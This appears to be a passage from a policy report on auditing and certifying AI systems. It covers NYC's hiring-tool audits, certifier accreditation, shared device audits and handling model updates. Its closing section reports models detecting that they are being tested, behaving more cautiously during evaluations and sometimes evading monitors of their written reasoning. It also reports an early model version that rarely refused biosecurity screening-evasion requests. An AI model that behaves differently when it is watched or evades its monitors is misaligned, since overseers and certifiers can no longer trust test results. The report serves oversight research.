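New York City has required audits of some AI hiring tools since July 2023. Each year an employer that uses one of these tools must have an independent auditor compare how often the tool favours applicants of different sexes and races, and must publish a summary. The main figure is the impact ratio. If a tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a reason to look for discrimination, but the city's law sets no pass mark.

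For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker would. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that should tell applicants about the tools. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, because it covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human decisions. Employers judge for themselves whether their tools do this, so two could use identical software and only one would need an audit.

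The published results looked good, with only 9 of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But in interviews for a companion study, people in the audit industry said that many hiring tools, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several auditors had clients that paid for an audit and then did not publish it. One employer had taken down a report that showed low ratios for two groups, though the researchers could not find out why.

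Employers have a good reason to hide a bad result, since a rejected applicant could use it in a lawsuit. The public reports therefore probably overrepresent good results, although the study could not prove this. An employer that compared its software with the published ratios might wrongly conclude that almost every tool on the market was fair.

Auditors can also get different results from the same tool. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the city's rules largely let auditors decide how to examine the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An audit can leave out data from certain periods if the report discloses this. Suppose one auditor uses three years of data and finds a ratio of 0.76, while another leaves out the first year, discloses this and finds 0.83. Both have followed the rules, but only the first result is below 0.8, the level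 under which US federal agencies generally treat a ratio as evidence of adverse impact.

The city's own checks were no more consistent. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a review that the New York State Comptroller published in December 2025. The city's consumer and worker protection department had found one problem in 32 published audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

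The audits would have been much more useful if the city had specified the method, including which years of data to use, and required auditors to send every report directly to the department. Direct reporting would have stopped employers from choosing which results the regulator saw.

### Making certifiers agree

Accreditation is the usual way to make certifiers more consistent. For AI management certificates, accreditation bodies can use ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for certifiers that ISO published in July 2025. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditation body, sets out the standard's requirements.

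A certifier cannot advise its clients on AI, information security, data protection or risk management, or do their internal audits under another name. Every auditor must understand AI, and each team must have expertise in the client's technical field, such as image recognition in healthcare. The certifier must use the standard's method to calculate how long an audit will take and cannot then shorten the audit, which makes it harder to win clients by offering quicker ones. Accreditation bodies check the certifier's documents and send staff to watch its auditors at work.

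These rules make certifiers work in similar ways, but they don't settle what counts as passing. Canada's accreditation body learned this from a pilot, according to *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness* (Sartoretto, 2025). It concluded that ISO/IEC 42001, the standard clients must meet, is intentionally general. For riskier uses, it recommends adding sector-specific rules, with criteria auditors can test and instructions on how many cases to sample. Food-safety certification already works this way.

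A regulator can also test the laboratories directly by sending them all the same product with known faults. Suppose the regulator alters a copy of the X-ray tool to miss 10% of collapsed lungs. A laboratory that tests this copy on 200 patients with a collapsed lung should find about 20 misses, though the number would usually vary between 12 and 28 by chance. A laboratory that reports 5 is probably using easy cases or counting badly. The regulator should send the tool through an ordinary client, because laboratories will take more care if they know they are being tested.

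Unlike this, the exercise that Oltmanns and colleagues ran would reveal different readings of the law. Once a year, the regulator could give every certifier the same file, compare their decisions and publish the right answer. It should also check real decisions. According to *Will the EU Medical Device Regulation help to improve the safety*, under EU device law the authorities that oversee notified bodies should review those bodies' clinical assessments to verify the conclusions.

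Brundage and colleagues want a non-profit "auditor of auditors" to do similar work for frontier AI. The government would approve its standards, and it could revoke an auditor's accreditation. They also want standard contract terms that prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor.

Stricter supervision can leave too few certifiers, at least for a while. After reporters tested notified bodies with an invented hip implant, closer scrutiny cut the number that could certify devices from 75 to 58, according to *The need for action by evaluators and decision makers in Europe*. By February 2020, only 11 had qualified under a tougher new law. The number has since recovered, and GÖG (2026), Austria's public health institute, surveyed all 53 bodies that now hold a designation for medical devices or diagnostic tests.

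### Sharing one audit between countries

A company that sells in several countries may face a separate audit in each, with different questions and possibly different results. Medical device makers can avoid some of this duplication. The FDA's *Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP)* explains that regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States recognise private auditing organisations, which check a manufacturer against all the participating countries' requirements in one visit. The FDA may accept the report in place of its own routine inspection.

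The audits are comparable because the regulators agreed on how to do them. According to the FDA, the regulators approved a common audit strategy, report requirements and method for calculating audit time. They also tried the programme from 2014 to 2016 before deciding that it worked.

The single audit covers how a manufacturer works, and each country still decides whether to allow a device on sale. AI regulators could divide the work in the same way. One auditor could check how a developer secures its models and records incidents, then share one report with every country. Each government could then decide how much risk to accept. The European Union is only an observer in the device programme, which suggests that even regulators with similar aims can be slow to rely on one another's auditors.

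### One national rule or many state rules

American states are now choosing different rules for AI audits, and companies would prefer a single set. The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, opposed California's SB 813 in a letter to the bill's sponsor two weeks before it became law. The alliance pointed out that the bill does not require an IVO to have any minimum experience, accreditation or independently validated methods. Two IVOs with the same state designation could therefore differ greatly in quality. The alliance wanted California to build on national and international standards instead.

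The alliance's criticism of the missing qualifications is fair, though the state agency can still add some when it writes the criteria. The alliance also has an interest in the outcome, since it would rather have companies assess their own high-risk systems than hire outside auditors.

The alliance also argued that auditing methods are still too immature for a state to start designating auditors. If so, it is also too early to impose one method nationwide. New York City's law shows the value of a local experiment. Researchers found its main weaknesses within months, and a national law with the same weaknesses would have affected far more applicants and been harder to change.

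Letting states try different rules is only useful if people can compare the results. A national rule could therefore set how auditors measure and report, while states decide which products need an audit and what result they must achieve. For hiring tools, Congress could define the impact ratio and the data that go into it. One state might then ban tools with a ratio below 0.8, while another might only require employers to publish the figure.

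This division makes less sense for catastrophic risks from frontier models. A developer usually offers the same model in every state, and an attack aided by the model could hit any of them. Fifty state assessments would mostly repeat one another and use up the few people who can do them. One national assessment would be better, but Congress should not block state audits until the national one is running.

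### When the product changes

Repeating the whole assessment after every small correction to a certified product would be wasteful and might discourage companies from fixing faults. The EU's AI Act therefore requires a new assessment only after a "substantial modification". A modification is substantial if the maker did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects whether the system meets the Act's requirements or changes the system's intended purpose.

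American law lets device makers agree on changes with the FDA in advance. The maker of the X-ray tool might expect to retrain it every few months for new models of X-ray machine. It would submit a plan describing these changes, the tests that each new version must pass and the risks if a change goes wrong. If the FDA approves the plan along with the device, the company can release updates that follow it without applying again. The company would generally need a new application if it wanted the tool to find broken ribs as well and the plan did not cover this.

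Such a plan works well for a tool with one purpose, but two problems remain. The company runs the tests itself, so an outside laboratory should repeat some of them on scans kept secret from the company. This need not take long, because the laboratory already has the scans and only has to run the new version. Small losses can also add up. If each of ten updates lowers the tool's sensitivity by half a percentage point, every version will look almost as good as the last, but sensitivity will have fallen from 95% to 90%. Each update should therefore be at least as good as the version that the FDA first approved.

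General-purpose models change too quickly for yearly checks. Under the rules NABCB sets out, the first yearly audit can come up to 12 months after certification, so a developer could release a model and replace it before the auditor returns. Clients must report major changes in their management system without delay, but a new model doesn't necessarily count as one.

Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding, and that the finding lapse automatically when one of its assumptions no longer holds. A finding might apply only to a named version of a model with its safety filters switched on. At set intervals, auditors would examine slow-changing matters such as how a company makes safety decisions. New releases and serious incidents would trigger extra reviews, and software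 would monitor for smaller changes between reviews.

A recent test shows why the version matters. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an outside assessment of whether OpenAI's model could help someone misuse biology. SecureBio got access on 26 October and tested several versions with different safeguards. One early version, without the separate filters that block dangerous biological content, rarely refused requests for help evading screening. SecureBio reported this, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release.

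The assessment led OpenAI to correct the fault before the release. But a certificate for "GPT-6.2 Astra" based on the first version would have described a model that customers never received. An assessor who retests a corrected model should also add new requests, in case the developer has fixed only the responses that the assessor reported.

A certifier can also make a certificate conditional on later checks. Dobrzynska and colleagues describe three new implants, including a leadless pacemaker, that a notified body certified before their long-term effects were known. The makers had to enter every patient in a registry, run a further study and report every three months. After seeing the results, the body cancelled one certificate and lifted the restrictions on another, while the third study continued. Few notified bodies set such conditions, but they would suit an AI tool that has passed its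 tests but whose performance in ordinary hospitals is not yet known.

### Hearing about harm

Even frequent tests will miss some faults that users find. European device law therefore makes manufacturers report most serious incidents to the authorities within 15 days, or within 10 if someone dies. Incidents involving the X-ray tool can be hard to spot, because a doctor may not realise that software moved a patient down the list. Hospitals need to record what the tool did with each scan, so that someone can check after a patient comes to harm.

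People also need somewhere to complain. New York City relies on complaints to enforce its hiring law, but when the comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, 75% never reached the right department. A regulator that receives few complaints because calls are misdirected might wrongly assume that the tools are working well.

### Who can stop a product

A certifier can end further sales of the X-ray tool by withdrawing a compulsory certificate, but only the state can order hospitals to stop using the copies they already have. If a hospital has cut its night staff because it relies on the tool, switching it off suddenly could delay treatment for more patients than the fault does. Someone has to weigh these dangers and give the company a chance to appeal. A private certifier might wait too long to act, because a wrong decision could expose it to a claim large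 enough to bankrupt it. These are good reasons to leave recalls and bans to public officials, as the FRONTIER Act does with its emergency orders.

Officials can act on a danger only if they know about it, and a certifier may be the first to find it. But under the confidentiality rules in NABCB's checklist, a certifier generally cannot tell outsiders about a client without the client's written consent, unless the law or a contract requires it. A certifier that found a deadly fault could withdraw the certificate but be unable to tell the regulator why. Any law that relies on private certifiers should therefore require them to report serious dangers immediately.

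### Models that recognise a test

All of these methods assume that a product behaves the same way in a test as in ordinary use. That assumption is safe for an X-ray tool, which cannot distinguish a test scan from any other, but not for the most capable general-purpose models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra, which found that the model showed more signs than before of detecting that it was being tested. In some tests it was also better at evading software that monitors its written reasoning.

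Other models react to who seems to be asking. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko reports an August 2026 experiment in which Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, gave models the same tasks but changed the user's apparent identity. Models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work for an AI company, though the effects were small on average. Older models sometimes mentioned in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do, which makes the problem harder to notice.

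Even a modest difference between a model's behaviour in tests and in ordinary use could invalidate a certificate. Suppose a model helps with 1% of dangerous requests in ordinary use, but only 0.1% when it recognises a test, and it recognises 80% of tests. A laboratory would measure a rate of about 0.28%. If the limit were 0.5%, the model would probably pass a large test, although its real rate was twice the limit. Running more tests would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error. Five laboratories could all get the same result, and their agreement would make the certificate look more reliable than it was.

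Car regulators faced this problem when Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect laboratory tests and reduce their emissions during them. Researchers noticed the difference by measuring emissions on ordinary roads. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, similarly told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model's behaviour when it does not detect that it is being observed.

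Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that sampling ordinary conversations does not reveal new problems before they happen. This is a serious limitation for catastrophic risks, because 10,000 ordinary conversations might not include any requests for help with a weapon. Sampling is more useful for common faults, such as omissions in medical summaries, where an auditor can compare error rates in real use and in the laboratory. But real conversations are private and the developer usually holds them, so a law would have to specify who may read them and under what protections.

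For the worst dangers, a certifier can put more weight on safeguards that do not depend on the model's own behaviour. SecureBio found that every version of GPT-6.2 Astra with the full production safeguards refused the screening-evasion requests, even at the early stage when the version without the separate filters rarely refused them. An assessor can test those filters directly by feeding them dangerous answers and counting how many get through, without needing the model to misbehave.
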